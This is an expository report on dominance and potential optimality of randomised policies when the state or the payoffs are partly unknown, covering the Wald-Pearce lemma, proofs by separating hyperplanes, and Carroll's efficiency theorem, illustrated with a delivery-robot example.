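# Dominance Between Randomised Policies When Payoffs Are Partly Unknown

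## Policies, payoffs and when one policy beats another

In decision theory, one policy dominates another when it does better whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. Someone who must act before those facts are known can then drop the worse policy without assigning them probabilities. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, trace the study of dominance to Pareto's work on social choice in 1906, Borel's on games in 1921 and Wald's on statistics in 1939.

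Dominance is most useful where probabilities are hard to defend. In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) consider a designer of auctions and sales who has a set of plausible scenarios and no view on how likely each one is. They call being dominated "a compelling reason to reject a mechanism", and they show that choosing the mechanism with the highest guaranteed revenue can mean choosing a dominated one. In their example, a seller knows the distribution of each of two bidders' values for an object but not how those values are correlated. Within a standard class of auctions, one with a random reserve price has the highest guaranteed revenue, but a slightly altered auction earns at least as much under every possible correlation and more under some. The drawback is that dominance may rule out little. In the settings they study, a large set of mechanisms survives.

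### What an agent chooses among

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. For example, a delivery robot in an office building might take the short corridor if its floor sensor reads dry and the long one if it reads wet. If the robot has three possible routes, it has nine such policies, since either sensor reading can go with any route. If only one situation can arise, a policy is just an action. Statistical decision rules have the same form, and *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) describes them as mappings that assign an action to each signal the decision maker may observe.

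A menu is the set of policies available for comparison. If no policy on one menu beats a given policy, a policy on a larger menu still might, so a claim that a policy is undominated is incomplete unless it specifies the menu. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (2014) defines a player's undominated strategies separately for each menu.

A randomised policy, or mixture, picks among other policies (or among actions) with stated probabilities, as when the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide which plan to follow. The agent sets these probabilities itself. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls them objective to distinguish them from the subjective probabilities in a belief, which express what the agent thinks about matters outside its control. The arithmetic is the same for both, and they are easy to confuse.

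A policy usually leads to a lottery over outcomes, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A payoff function (economists also say utility function) gives each outcome a number, so that lotteries can be compared by expected payoff, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. These numbers contain more information than a ranking. Suppose that a parcel on time is worth 1, a late parcel 0.6 and a broken parcel 0. A route that delivers on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the parcel has an expected payoff of 0.7, so it beats a route that is certain to be late. If a late parcel is worth 0.8 instead, the route that is certain to be late is better, although the order of the three outcomes has not changed. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs, so adding ten to every payoff, or doubling them all, does not change any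 choice.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent, or whoever judges it, may not know the state of the world, the payoffs of the outcomes, or even how the outcomes rank.

The state of the world is the set of facts that determine which outcome a policy produces. The robot may not know some of these facts, such as whether the floor is wet. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, say 0.3 for wet and 0.7 for dry, and it turns each policy into a single lottery over outcomes.

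Someone can know the full ranking of outcomes without knowing their payoffs. For example, everyone may agree that a parcel on time is better than a late one, and a late one better than a broken one, though nobody has said how much better. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) starts from a planner who knows how each person ranks the alternatives but not the payoff functions behind the rankings.

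Even the ranking may be partly unknown. Carroll gives the example of school districts that ask families only for their top few choices, which leaves their ranking of the other schools unknown. The robot's owners might never have considered whether blocking a fire door is worse than breaking a parcel.

Both gaps in what is known about payoffs can be handled with a plausible set, which contains every payoff function consistent with what is known. If only the ranking of outcomes is known, the set contains every payoff function that agrees with it. If the ranking is itself in doubt, the set contains functions that rank outcomes differently. Knowledge can also come in mixed forms. *Efficiency under a Combination of Ordinal and Cardinal Information on Preferences* (Athanassoglou, 2011) studies the allocation of objects to people when some have supplied a complete ranking and, for the others, the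 planner has a set of benchmark payoff functions from which their true one can be built.

Most formal work writes a single number for each policy in each case, which makes it easy to confuse ignorance of the state with ignorance of payoffs. Curello and colleagues point out that this number is most naturally a composite of two functions. The first takes a policy and a case to an outcome, and the second takes that outcome to a payoff. A wet floor changes the first function, while a new view of how bad a breakage is changes the second. *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015) likewise separates two kinds of uncertainty, and uses lotteries for the uncertainty over outcomes.

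### The delivery robot

This report uses one constructed example throughout. The robot's payoff for a shift is the number of deliveries minus *c* times the number of breakages. The owners know only that *c* lies strictly between 1 and 4, so a breakage cancels out more than one delivery but fewer than four. The menu has four policies. Their deliveries and breakages are averages over many shifts, so some are fractions. Averages are enough here because the payoff adds up deliveries and subtracts a fixed amount for each breakage.

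| Policy | Deliveries | Breakages | Payoff at *c* = 1 | Payoff at *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

Policy A is fast, B takes no risks, and C and D are compromises between them, though C is a poor one. D beats C at every value of *c* left open, from 1 to 4. Its lead is 2.1 at *c* = 1 and 2.4 at *c* = 4, and because each payoff is linear in *c*, the lead is linear too (it equals 2 + 0.1*c*), so it stays positive between those values. The first two columns are enough to show this here, since D makes more deliveries and breaks less, but checking the ends also works in harder cases. Cheng and Börgers state the general principle that where expected payoff is linear, it is enough to compare policies in a few cases, provided that every other case is a weighted average of those few.

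None of A, B and D is better than another for every value of *c*. A has the highest payoff of the four policies when *c* is below 4/3, D when *c* is between 4/3 and 8/3, and B when *c* is above 8/3. Because the owners don't know *c*, they don't know how these three policies rank. For example, ten deliveries with three breakages are better than four with none if *c* is below 2, and worse if *c* is above 2.

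### Dominated, undominated, potentially optimal

Let *x* be a policy on the menu and *p* a mixture of policies on the menu, possibly with all its weight on one policy. Let *k* be a case left open, which may be a state of the world or a payoff function in the plausible set. Let *u*(*x*, *k*) be the expected payoff of *x* in case *k*. For a mixture, *u*(*p*, *k*) is the average of its policies' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities in *p*.

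- *x* is strictly dominated if there is a *p* such that, for every *k*, *u*(*p*, *k*) > *u*(*x*, *k*).
- *x* is weakly dominated if there is a *p* such that, for every *k*, *u*(*p*, *k*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *k*), and for at least one *k* the inequality is strict.
- *x* is undominated, in the strict sense, if for every *p* there is a *k* such that *u*(*p*, *k*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *k*).
- *x* is potentially optimal if there is a *k* such that, for every policy *y* on the menu, *u*(*x*, *k*) ≥ *u*(*y*, *k*).

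*x* is undominated in the weak sense if every *p* either does worse than *x* in some case or ties with it in all of them. A policy that is undominated in the weak sense is also undominated in the strict sense, but the reverse is not always true.

When the state of the world is unknown, *k* in the last definition ranges over beliefs about the state, and *x* is potentially optimal if some belief makes its expected payoff at least as high as that of every rival. Dominance can still be tested state by state. The expected payoff under a belief is a weighted average of the payoffs in each state, so a mixture that has a higher payoff than a rival in every state also has a higher expected payoff under every belief.

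Strict and weak dominance differ in a game that Battigalli uses as an illustration. One action gives a payoff of 4 if the other player moves left and 1 if the other player moves right. A second action gives 4 and 0. The first action weakly dominates the second but does not strictly dominate it, because the payoffs are equal on the left and the first action's is higher on the right. The second action is still potentially optimal, because a player who is certain that the other will move left gets 4 from either action. A player with any doubt should choose the first.

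In the robot example, any policy that is weakly dominated for *c* strictly between 1 and 4 is also strictly dominated. The payoff lead of one policy, or of a mixture of policies, over another policy is a straight line in *c*. If that line is never negative and equals zero at some value strictly inside the range, it is zero throughout. Weak dominance requires the lead to be positive somewhere, so it must be positive at every value of *c* strictly between 1 and 4.

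The sources use other terms for the same concepts. Battigalli calls a potentially optimal action "justifiable". Cheng and Börgers note that statisticians call a decision rule "admissible" if it is not weakly dominated and "Bayesian" if it is best under some belief.

### The order of the quantifiers

Two of the definitions differ mainly in the order of their quantifiers. A policy is undominated if, for every rival, there is a case in which it does at least as well as that rival. The case may change with the rival. A policy is potentially optimal if there is a single case in which it does at least as well as every rival. A policy therefore fails the first definition if one rival beats it in every case, and fails the second if in every case some rival beats it, even if the rival differs from case to case.

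If D is removed from the robot's options, either A or B beats C at every value of *c* between 1 and 4, but neither does so across the whole range. A beats C when *c* is below about 2.86 but loses to it at higher values, where breakages are more harmful. B beats C when *c* is above 1.25 but loses to it at lower values, where breakages are less harmful. A mixture of A and B beats C at every value of *c* in the range.

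The gap has a size. A's lead over C is 4 − 1.4*c*, and B's lead is 1.6*c* − 2. Count the two ends of the range in for convenience. A's lead is smallest at *c* = 4, where it is −1.6, and B's is smallest at *c* = 1, where it is −0.4. The better of these two worst results is −0.4, so whichever rival one names in advance may fall short of C. Now let the rival depend on *c*. The larger of the two leads is smallest at *c* = 2, where A and B both earn 4 and C earns 2.8, and even there it is 1.2. In symbols, with *d*(*y*, *c*) for the lead of rival *y* over C:

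max over *y* of min over *c* of *d*(*y*, *c*) = −0.4 < 1.2 = min over *c* of max over *y* of *d*(*y*, *c*).

The left side cannot exceed the right. A rival's worst lead is at most its lead in any particular case, which is at most the largest lead any rival has in that case. Battigalli derives the inequality for any finite table of numbers and notes that it can be strict, as it is here.

The literature on imprecise probability, which gives an agent a set of probability distributions instead of one, has separate names for the two orders. Under maximality, an option is acceptable if, for each rival, some distribution in the set gives the option at least as high an expected payoff. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that this distribution may differ from rival to rival. Under E-admissibility, the same distribution must work for every rival, so every E-admissible option is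 maximal, but a maximal option need not be E-admissible. The two rules agree once the options include randomised decisions, according to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018).

A potentially optimal policy is never strictly dominated. This half of the connection between dominance and optimality needs no conditions. Suppose that a mixture beats *x* in every case. The mixture's payoff in a given case *k* is an average of the payoffs of the policies in it, so it can exceed *u*(*x*, *k*) only if at least one of those payoffs does. In every case, then, some policy on the menu beats *x*, so *x* is never best and is not potentially optimal.

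The converse is harder to settle. Suppose that in every case some rival beats *x*, though the rival may differ from case to case. Is there then a single rival, possibly randomised, that beats *x* in every case? Cheng and Börgers explain why economists care about the answer. Economists can safely predict that rational agents avoid dominated options, because this holds whatever the agents' beliefs or tastes. If every undominated option is the best choice in some case, no sharper prediction is equally safe. If some undominated options are not best in any case, then ruling out only dominated options leaves policies that no expected-payoff maximiser would choose under any belief or payoff function still considered possible. Which of these holds depends on the menu and the set of cases. The question for the rest of this report is when the existence of a rival that beats *x* in each case guarantees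 a single rival that beats *x* in all of them.

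## With known payoffs, a policy that no mixture beats is best for some belief

In the simplest case, the payoff of every policy in every state is known, and only the state is uncertain. Suppose there are finitely many policies and states. If under every belief about the state some rival beats policy *x*, then a single mixture of policies beats *x* in every state.

- A policy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is best on the menu for at least one belief.
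- A policy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is best on the menu for at least one belief that gives every state a positive probability. Such a belief has "full support".

Battigalli calls the first part the Wald-Pearce lemma, after the statistician Abraham Wald and the game theorist David Pearce, and *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) uses the same name.

### A safe policy between two gambles

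Cheng and Börgers illustrate the theorem with two small tables that differ in one policy. The state is L or R. T yields 1 in R and 0 in L, B yields 1 in L and 0 in R, and M yields the same payoff in both states.

| Policy | Payoff in L | Payoff in R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
| M, first table | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| M, second table | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

If L has probability *q*, the expected payoff of T is 1 − *q* and that of B is *q*, and the larger is never below 0.5. An M with a payoff of 0.4 in both states is therefore never best, whatever the agent believes. Yet neither T nor B dominates M, since T has a lower payoff than M in L and B has a lower payoff than M in R. A mixture that picks T or B with probability one half each has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states, so it strictly dominates M. Any other mixture of the two that gives T a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 also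 strictly dominates M.

If M instead pays 0.7, a mixture of T and B must pick B with probability above 0.7 to beat it in L, and T with probability above 0.7 to beat it in R. No mixture can do both, so by the theorem M is best for some belief. One such belief is that L and R are equally likely, which gives M an expected payoff of 0.7 and T and B 0.5 each. M is best for any *q* from 0.3 to 0.7.

Even with a payoff of 0.7, M is not best in either state, because an agent who knew the state would choose B or T and get 1. The theorem therefore has to refer to beliefs and not only to states, since a compromise policy may be worth choosing only because the agent is unsure.

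The rivals must also include mixtures. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a game in which one strategy is never a best response, although no single strategy dominates it, even weakly. M at 0.4 is another such case.

The agent does not need to toss a coin. Battigalli proves that a mixture is best under a belief only if every policy it might pick is also best under that belief. For example, an agent who thinks L has probability 0.3 expects 0.7 from T and only 0.5 from the half-half mixture. The mixture is useful because it lets us show that M is a bad choice without knowing what the agent believes.

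### How randomising closes the gap

In the delivery robot example without D, the better of A and B always leads C by at least 1.2, but either one, if chosen in advance, could trail C by 0.4 or more. To turn this into a problem about states, suppose that a breakage offsets exactly 1 delivery on shifts when the robot carries books and exactly 4 on shifts when it carries glassware, and that the owners don't know which kind of shift is coming.

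Let a mixture pick A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Its lead over C is 3*p* − 0.4 on book shifts and 4.4 − 6*p* on glassware shifts. The first lead grows with *p* and the second shrinks, so the guaranteed lead is largest where they are equal, at *p* = 8/15. Both leads are then 1.2, so randomising closes the gap completely.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two numbers always meet in this way when both the policies and the states are finite in number. Write *D*(*p*, *q*) for the lead of mixture *p* over *x* under belief *q*. Then

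max over *p* of min over *q* of *D*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *D*(*p*, *q*).

The left side is positive exactly when some mixture beats *x* under every belief. This is strict dominance, since a mixture beats *x* under every belief exactly when it beats *x* in every state. The right side is positive exactly when, for each belief, some alternative beats *x*, which means *x* is never best. Since the two sides are equal, a policy is strictly dominated exactly when it is never best. Battigalli proves the lemma this way. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* describes the same step as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the belief and the other picks an alternative to *x*.

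This proof is short because it relies on von Neumann's theorem. Two other proofs use a more elementary fact about shapes and also show where the mixture and the belief come from.

### Building the mixture

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In general, it is the set of points whose coordinates, multiplied by fixed weights and added up, give a fixed number. If two closed convex sets share no point, and at least one is bounded, then some hyperplane passes between them without touching either.

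Fishburn (1975), in *Separation theorems and expected utilities*, supplied the idea of applying this fact to the leads of the rivals, and Cheng and Börgers build their proof on it. Let *x* be a policy that is not best for any belief, and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be its rivals. For each belief *q*, list the expected leads of the rivals over *x*:

*c*(*q*) = (*u*(*x*₁, *q*) − *u*(*x*, *q*), …, *u*(*x*ₙ, *q*) − *u*(*x*, *q*)).

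Each list is a point with *n* coordinates, one per rival. Let *C* be the set of these points for all beliefs *q*. The set of beliefs is convex, closed and bounded, and expected payoffs are linear in the belief, so *C* is also convex, closed and bounded. Let *N* be the set of points with no positive coordinate. If *c*(*q*) were in *N*, no rival would do better than *x* under *q*, so *x* would be best. Since *x* is never best, *C* and *N* have no points in common.

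So there are weights λ = (λ₁, …, λₙ) and a number ε such that the weighted sum λ · *c* is above ε at every point of *C* and below ε at every point of *N*. No weight can be negative, because if λ₁ were, a point of *N* with a sufficiently negative first coordinate would have a weighted sum above ε. The point (0, …, 0) belongs to *N* and has a weighted sum of 0, so ε is positive. The weights therefore can't all be zero, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The mixture that picks each *x*ᵢ with probability λᵢ has a positive lead over *x* under every belief, including certainty about any one state, so it strictly dominates *x*.

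In the first T/M/B table, T leads M by 0.6 − *q* and B leads M by *q* − 0.4. *C* is the line segment from (0.6, −0.4) to (−0.4, 0.6). The coordinates of every point on it add up to 0.2, so equal weights give 0.1, which is the amount by which the half-half mixture beats M in both states.

### Building the belief

The classical proof runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an undominated policy and finds a belief, and its coordinates are payoffs in each state instead of leads of each rival. Let *F* be the set of payoff lists (*u*(*p*, 1), …, *u*(*p*, *m*)) that mixtures *p* of the policies on the menu can produce in the *m* states. Let *G* be the set of lists that are higher than *x*'s in every state. Both are convex. If *x* is not strictly dominated, they do not meet, so some hyperplane separates them, though it may touch one or both. There are weights *q*₁, …, *q*ₘ, not all zero, such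 that

*q* · *f* ≤ *q* · *g* for every *f* in *F* and every *g* in *G*.

Again, no weight can be negative. *G* contains lists with arbitrarily high payoffs in any one state, so a negative weight on that state would make the right side arbitrarily low. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights *q* are a belief. *G* also contains lists arbitrarily close to *x*'s own, so *q* · *f* cannot exceed *x*'s expected payoff under *q*. Hence *x* is best for *q*.

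In the second table, *F* is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0). The line where the two payoffs add up to 1.4 touches the triangle only at M. This line weights the two payoffs equally, as the even belief does.

Both proofs give the same theorem in the finite case. Cheng and Börgers prefer the proof that uses the leads because its space has one dimension per rival. With a finite menu, that space stays finite-dimensional even when there are too many cases to reduce to a finite list of states. This happens, for example, when the cases are all the increasing payoff functions over a range of sums of money.

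### Beliefs that give every state some weight

A weakly dominated policy can still be best for a belief that gives some state zero probability, as in Battigalli's game of left and right moves. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) makes the same point for statistical rules. But a policy that is best for a full-support belief, which gives every state positive probability, cannot be weakly dominated by another policy or a mixture. If a mixture does at least as well as *x* in every state and better in one, its expected payoff under that belief is higher than *x*'s. At least one policy in the mixture must then have a higher expected payoff than *x*, so *x* is not best.

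For the converse, suppose that *x* is not best for any full-support belief. The leads under full-support beliefs form a convex set that does not meet *N*, but the set need not be closed, so separation guarantees only that some mixture's lead over *x* is never negative. That lead might be zero under every belief, in which case the mixture ties with *x*. By a lemma of Fishburn's, one can always choose a mixture whose lead is also positive somewhere. Cheng and Börgers give the proof, by induction on the number of rivals, in an online appendix.

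Two rivals are enough to show why this holds. Assume, for contradiction, that *x* is not even tied for best at any full-support belief. Suppose also that neither rival alone beats *x*, and that their half-half mixture ties with *x* under every belief, so the rivals' leads over *x* always add up to zero. Then the first rival's lead is zero or negative at some full-support belief. At another, the second rival's lead is zero or negative, so the first's is zero or positive. Somewhere on the line between these two beliefs, both leads are exactly zero. There *x* ties for best, which contradicts the assumption. With more rivals, the same averaging removes one positive lead at a time.

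The rest follows from the lemma. Certainty about a state is a limit of full-support beliefs, so a mixture's lead over *x* that is never negative under those beliefs is not negative in any state. The lead must be positive in at least one state, or it would be zero under all beliefs. The mixture therefore weakly dominates *x*.

*Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that, for a single decision maker with generic payoffs, if some mixture of a policy's rivals weakly dominates it, then some mixture also strictly dominates it. "Generic" means that the claim may fail only for a negligible set of payoff tables, roughly those with exact coincidences. This is less reassuring for complete plans than for single actions, because the structure of the problem can make two plans tie exactly. For example, two of the robot's plans that differ only in what to do when the floor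 sensor reads wet have the same payoff in any state where the sensor is sure to read dry. A small change in how much each outcome is worth does not remove the tie.

### Cheng and Börgers's general theorems

The argument through the leads does not require the cases to be beliefs. Cheng and Börgers keep the menu finite and let the set *Y* of cases be any set of points in a vector space, with a payoff *u*(*x*, *y*) for each policy and case. They use "optimal" for what this report calls potentially optimal, and distinguish two stronger properties. A policy is interior optimal if it is best in some case in the relative interior of *Y*, meaning a case from which one can move a little way in any direction that *Y* extends without leaving *Y*. When the cases are beliefs, the interior cases are those with full support. A policy is uniquely optimal if in some case it has a strictly higher payoff than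 every other policy.

They also call a policy redundant if some mixture of the other policies has the same payoff in every case. An M with a payoff of exactly 0.5 is redundant because the half-half mixture of T and B matches it in both states. No mixture weakly dominates this M, and it is best under the even belief, but no belief makes it the only best policy.

| If a policy is | then it is | provided that |
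|---|---|---|
| optimal | not strictly dominated | (no condition) |
| interior optimal | not weakly dominated | *u* is linear in the case |
| uniquely optimal | neither weakly dominated nor redundant | (no condition) |
| not strictly dominated | optimal | *Y* is convex and compact, *u* is linear and continuous |
| not weakly dominated | optimal | *Y* is convex, *u* is linear |
| not weakly dominated | interior optimal | *Y* is convex and finite-dimensional, *u* is linear |
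| neither weakly dominated nor redundant | uniquely optimal | *Y* is convex, *u* is linear |

Beliefs over finitely many states meet all these conditions. The set of beliefs is convex and compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded), and expected payoff is linear and continuous in the belief.

The second row relies on linearity. Suppose that *x* is best in an interior case *y*, and that a mixture weakly dominates *x*, with a positive lead in some other case *y*\*. The mixture must tie with *x* at *y*. Because *y* is interior, there are cases a little way from *y* in the direction opposite to *y*\*. The lead is linear, so it is negative in those cases, which contradicts the assumption that the mixture weakly dominates *x*.

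The converse results fail without convexity. With M at 0.7, if *Y* contains only the two states, with no beliefs in between, M is undominated but not optimal. Cheng and Börgers give an example with four policies, whose payoffs in two cases are (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The second and fourth policies are neither weakly dominated nor redundant, yet no policy is uniquely optimal, because two policies tie at 2 in each case. If the agent may also be unsure which case holds, the second policy is uniquely optimal for any belief that gives the first case a positive probability below one half.

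Compactness matters for a different reason. A set of cases with a missing edge can lack the case in which a policy would be best. In another of their examples, a case is a pair of numbers (*y*₁, *y*₂), each at most 1. One policy pays *y*₁, a second pays *y*₂, and a third always pays 0. *Y* contains every pair whose sum is positive, and the pairs whose sum is zero if *y*₁ is negative. At least one number in each pair is positive, so the third policy is never best. Yet no mixture strictly dominates it. Any uneven mixture of the first two policies pays less than 0 in some cases near one end of the line where the sum is zero, and the even mixture pays exactly 0 on the half of that line that *Y* includes. The even mixture does weakly dominate the third policy, which fits the fifth row of the table.

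This generality gave Cheng and Börgers a result about sources of information that they believe is new. Suppose that three states are equally likely and that an agent can consult one of four sources before making a decision. Each of the first three says whether one particular state holds. The fourth reveals the exact state with probability 1/4 and otherwise narrows it down to two equally likely ones. None of the first three is at least as useful as the fourth for every decision, because each can identify only one of the states and the fourth can identify any of them. But picking one of the first three at random reveals the exact state with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves two equally likely ones. This is at least as useful as the fourth source for every decision, so the fourth is never the only best source.

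Uniquely optimal policies matter to an agent that wants to shorten its menu without ever losing a best choice. Cheng and Börgers prove that if no two policies are identical and the conditions in the table hold, the uniquely optimal policies form the only smallest list that contains a best policy for every case. Their proof includes a procedure for finding that list. The agent deletes any policy that a mixture of the remaining ones weakly dominates or matches exactly, and repeats this until it can delete no more. The order of deletion does not affect the result. When M's payoff is 0.5, the procedure deletes M and leaves T and B, one of which is always best.

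### How many policies a dominating mixture needs

Long (2024) proves in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* that if *x* is strictly dominated, then some mixture of at most *m* of the other policies strictly dominates it, where *m* is the number of states. This is useful when a menu contains thousands of policies, because a mixture of most of them would be hard to find or explain. With ten policies and four states, a mixture of at most four policies is enough, and the T/M/B tables need at most two because they have two states.

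In the first of Long's two proofs, each rival beats *x* on a region of beliefs with a flat boundary, and if *x* is never best, these regions together cover all beliefs. The proof discards rivals one at a time for as long as the remaining regions still cover everything. Each remaining rival then has at least one belief at which it alone beats *x*. If more than *m* rivals remained, we could take one such belief for each. Beliefs over *m* states have only *m* − 1 free coordinates, because the probabilities add up to 1. Radon's theorem says that any *d* + 2 or more points in *d* dimensions can be split into two groups so that some point *z* is a weighted average of each group. Some remaining rival beats *x* at *z*. Its own belief is in one of the groups, so it does not beat *x* at any belief in the other group. Since its lead over *x* is linear in the belief, it does not beat *x* at any weighted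 average of that other group either, which contradicts its beating *x* at *z*. So at most *m* rivals remain, *x* is still never best against them, and by the theorem some mixture of those rivals alone dominates *x*.

Long's second proof uses payoff lists, as the classical construction does. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in *d* dimensions is also a weighted average of at most *d* + 1 of them. Applying this directly to payoffs in *m* states gives up to *m* + 1 policies, one too many. Long removes the extra policy with a version of the theorem for cones. Another way is to raise the mixture's payoffs equally in all states until no mixture can go higher. The result still dominates *x* and lies on a flat outer face of the set of payoff lists. This face has at most *m* − 1 dimensions, so the original theorem gives at most *m* policies.

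No smaller bound holds in general. Let *x* pay 1 in every state, and for each of the *m* states, let one rival pay 2*m* in that state and 0 elsewhere. Mixing all the rivals equally pays 2 in every state. Any mixture that leaves out a rival pays 0 in that rival's state, where *x* pays 1.

### From Wald to Pearce

Wald proved a closely related result in the 1940s, while treating statistics as a game against an unknown state. A class of statistical decision rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. By Wald's complete class theorem, the rules that are best for some prior belief form a complete class under suitable conditions.

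For finite problems, this follows from the theorem above. If a rule *x* is not best for any belief, some mixture strictly dominates it. Among all mixtures that do at least as well as *x* in every state, let *m* be one with the highest total payoff across the states. Such a mixture exists because the set is closed and bounded. Nothing weakly dominates *m*, since anything that did would have a higher total. If *m* is added to the menu as a policy, then by the theorem it is best for some full-support belief. It also weakly dominates *x*, because its total is higher. An agent who considers only mixtures that are best for some full-support belief therefore loses nothing, since for any policy outside that class, some mixture in it is at least as good in every state.

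Ferguson's 1967 textbook states both directions for statisticians. Cheng and Börgers match their results to its theorems that a rule that is best for a full-support prior is admissible, and that an admissible rule is best for some prior. They add that the prior in the second theorem can also have full support, and write that the statistical literature does not seem to have noted this. *Bayes with No Shame* presents the finite case with a picture like the one in the classical proof, but upside down because statisticians count losses. A hyperplane touches the set of achievable risks from below, and its weights are the prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that in larger problems some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are best for a prior. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) recovers an exact match by letting probabilities be infinitely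 small.

According to Cheng and Börgers, Fishburn's 1975 paper on lotteries contains the result on uniquely optimal choices under more general assumptions about lotteries and payoff functions than theirs, but nothing on interior optimality.

Pearce (1984) brought the result to game theory in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, where he studied what follows from the players' rationality and information alone. Here the "states" are the other player's actions. Two of his lemmas correspond to the two parts of the theorem, and he proved them from the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games. Long credits Bernheim with reaching the equivalence independently in the same year, using separating hyperplanes. Both applied it repeatedly. Deleting each player's strategies that are never a best response, round after round, leaves the same strategies as deleting strictly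 dominated ones in the same way. Battigalli describes Pearce's result as a rediscovery and points out that Pearce cited the earlier statistical versions.

### What the supporting belief is worth

The theorem guarantees that a supporting belief exists, but that belief may be unreasonable, and possibly no one, including the agent, holds it. At the outset, Battigalli sets aside the question of how beliefs arise.

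All four of the robot's policies are available again. If *q* is the probability of a glassware shift, a breakage is as bad as losing 1 + 3*q* deliveries on average, so the fast policy A is best only if *q* is at most 1/9. A is undominated, so the theorem gives no reason to reject it. But if the owners' records show glassware on half of all shifts, then *q* = 1/2 and the expected payoff of A is 2.5, against 4.25 for D. The records therefore give the owners a good reason to reject A.

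The range of beliefs that make an undominated policy best gives some idea of how much the agent must assume to choose it. M is undominated whether its payoff is 0.7 or 0.5, but it is best for any probability of L from 0.3 to 0.7 in the first case and only for a probability of 0.5 in the second. In games with more than two players, the agent may also have to believe that the other players' choices are correlated, which may be hard to justify if they choose separately.

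The theorem also takes the payoffs as given, and changing them can change whether a policy is dominated even if the order of outcomes stays the same. If every payoff in the first T/M/B table is replaced by its square root, the payoffs of T and B are still 0 and 1, but M's becomes about 0.63 and no mixture beats it any more. Someone who knows only that M's payoff lies between the other two therefore cannot tell whether M is dominated. Taking square roots makes the agent more risk-averse, because the square root is a concave function. Curello and colleagues prove that increasing risk aversion separately in each state never turns an undominated policy into a dominated one, because if the more cautious agent prefers a mixture to *x* in some state, the less cautious agent does too. They also show that, apart from some degenerate cases in which payoffs become constant, no other kind of change to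 the payoffs guarantees this for every finite problem.

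## Payoffs known only to lie within a set

The robot's owners may know exactly what each policy will deliver and break but not know how much a breakage should count. They cannot work this out from a belief about the state of the world. For this kind of uncertainty, Carroll proved in 2010 that a lottery is a best choice under some payoff functions that are still plausible if no other lottery is sure to be better. The theorem holds for one person or for several.

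### Carroll's theorem

Take finitely many alternatives and *n* people. Write *u*ᵢ for a payoff function of person *i* and *u*ᵢ(*L*) for its expected value under a lottery *L*. The planner knows only that person *i*'s true function lies in a plausible set *U*ᵢ, which must be nonempty, convex and relatively open. A lottery *L*′ dominates *L* if two things hold for every choice of one function from each set:

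- *u*ᵢ(*L*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*L*) for every person *i*, and
- the inequality is strict for at least one person.

In other words, moving from *L* to *L*′ is a Pareto improvement (better for someone and worse for nobody) whatever the true functions are. The theorem states that if no lottery dominates *L*, then there are functions *u*ᵢ in *U*ᵢ and weights λᵢ > 0 such that *L* maximises

λ₁*u*₁ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

over all lotteries. *L* is then Pareto efficient for those functions, because a Pareto improvement would raise the sum. The weights have to be positive for this, since a gain to someone with zero weight would leave the sum unchanged. The converse is easy and needs no conditions on the sets. If *L*′ dominated *L*, it would have a higher sum for every choice of plausible functions and positive weights. When the planner knows each person's ranking and nothing more, the result is the ordinal efficiency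 welfare theorem, which Andrew McLennan had already proved.

A set is relatively open if every point in it lies in its relative interior, which means that it contains none of its edges. For example, the robot's plausible payoff functions form a line segment without its endpoints, so any value of *c* in the range can be raised or lowered slightly without leaving the range. If the owners also allowed *c* = 4, the set would no longer be relatively open, because any increase from 4 leads out of it. Exact knowledge does not stop a set from being relatively open. A single payoff function is a relatively open set because it extends in no direction, and learning that someone is indifferent between two alternatives only removes a direction in which the set can extend.

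With one person, Carroll's dominance is strict dominance, because *L*′ must be better under every plausible function. With several people, he notes, it requires that nobody is worse off under any of their plausible functions and that at least one person is better off under all of theirs.

### The robot's policies again

The alternatives can be the policies on the robot's menu, so that lotteries are mixtures of policies. Each value of *c* gives a list of payoffs for A, B and C, (10 − 3*c*, 4, 6 − 1.6*c*). As *c* runs from 1 to 4, these lists form a line segment, so the set is convex and relatively open, and the theorem applies.

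As before, neither A nor B alone dominates C, but their half-half mixture does. The mixture averages 7 deliveries and 1.5 breakages. At *c* = 1 it is worth 5.5 and C is worth 4.4, and at *c* = 4 it is worth 1 and C is worth −0.4. Its lead over C is 1 + 0.1*c*, so the owners can reject C without settling on a value for *c*.

A fourth policy, D, makes one more delivery than the half-half mixture, with the same breakages. At *c* = 2, D earns 5, A and B earn 4 each, and C earns 2.8. No mixture of A, B and C can earn more than 4 at this value, so D is undominated. This one value of *c* is enough for all of the infinitely many mixtures, so there is no need to find a suitable *c* for each.

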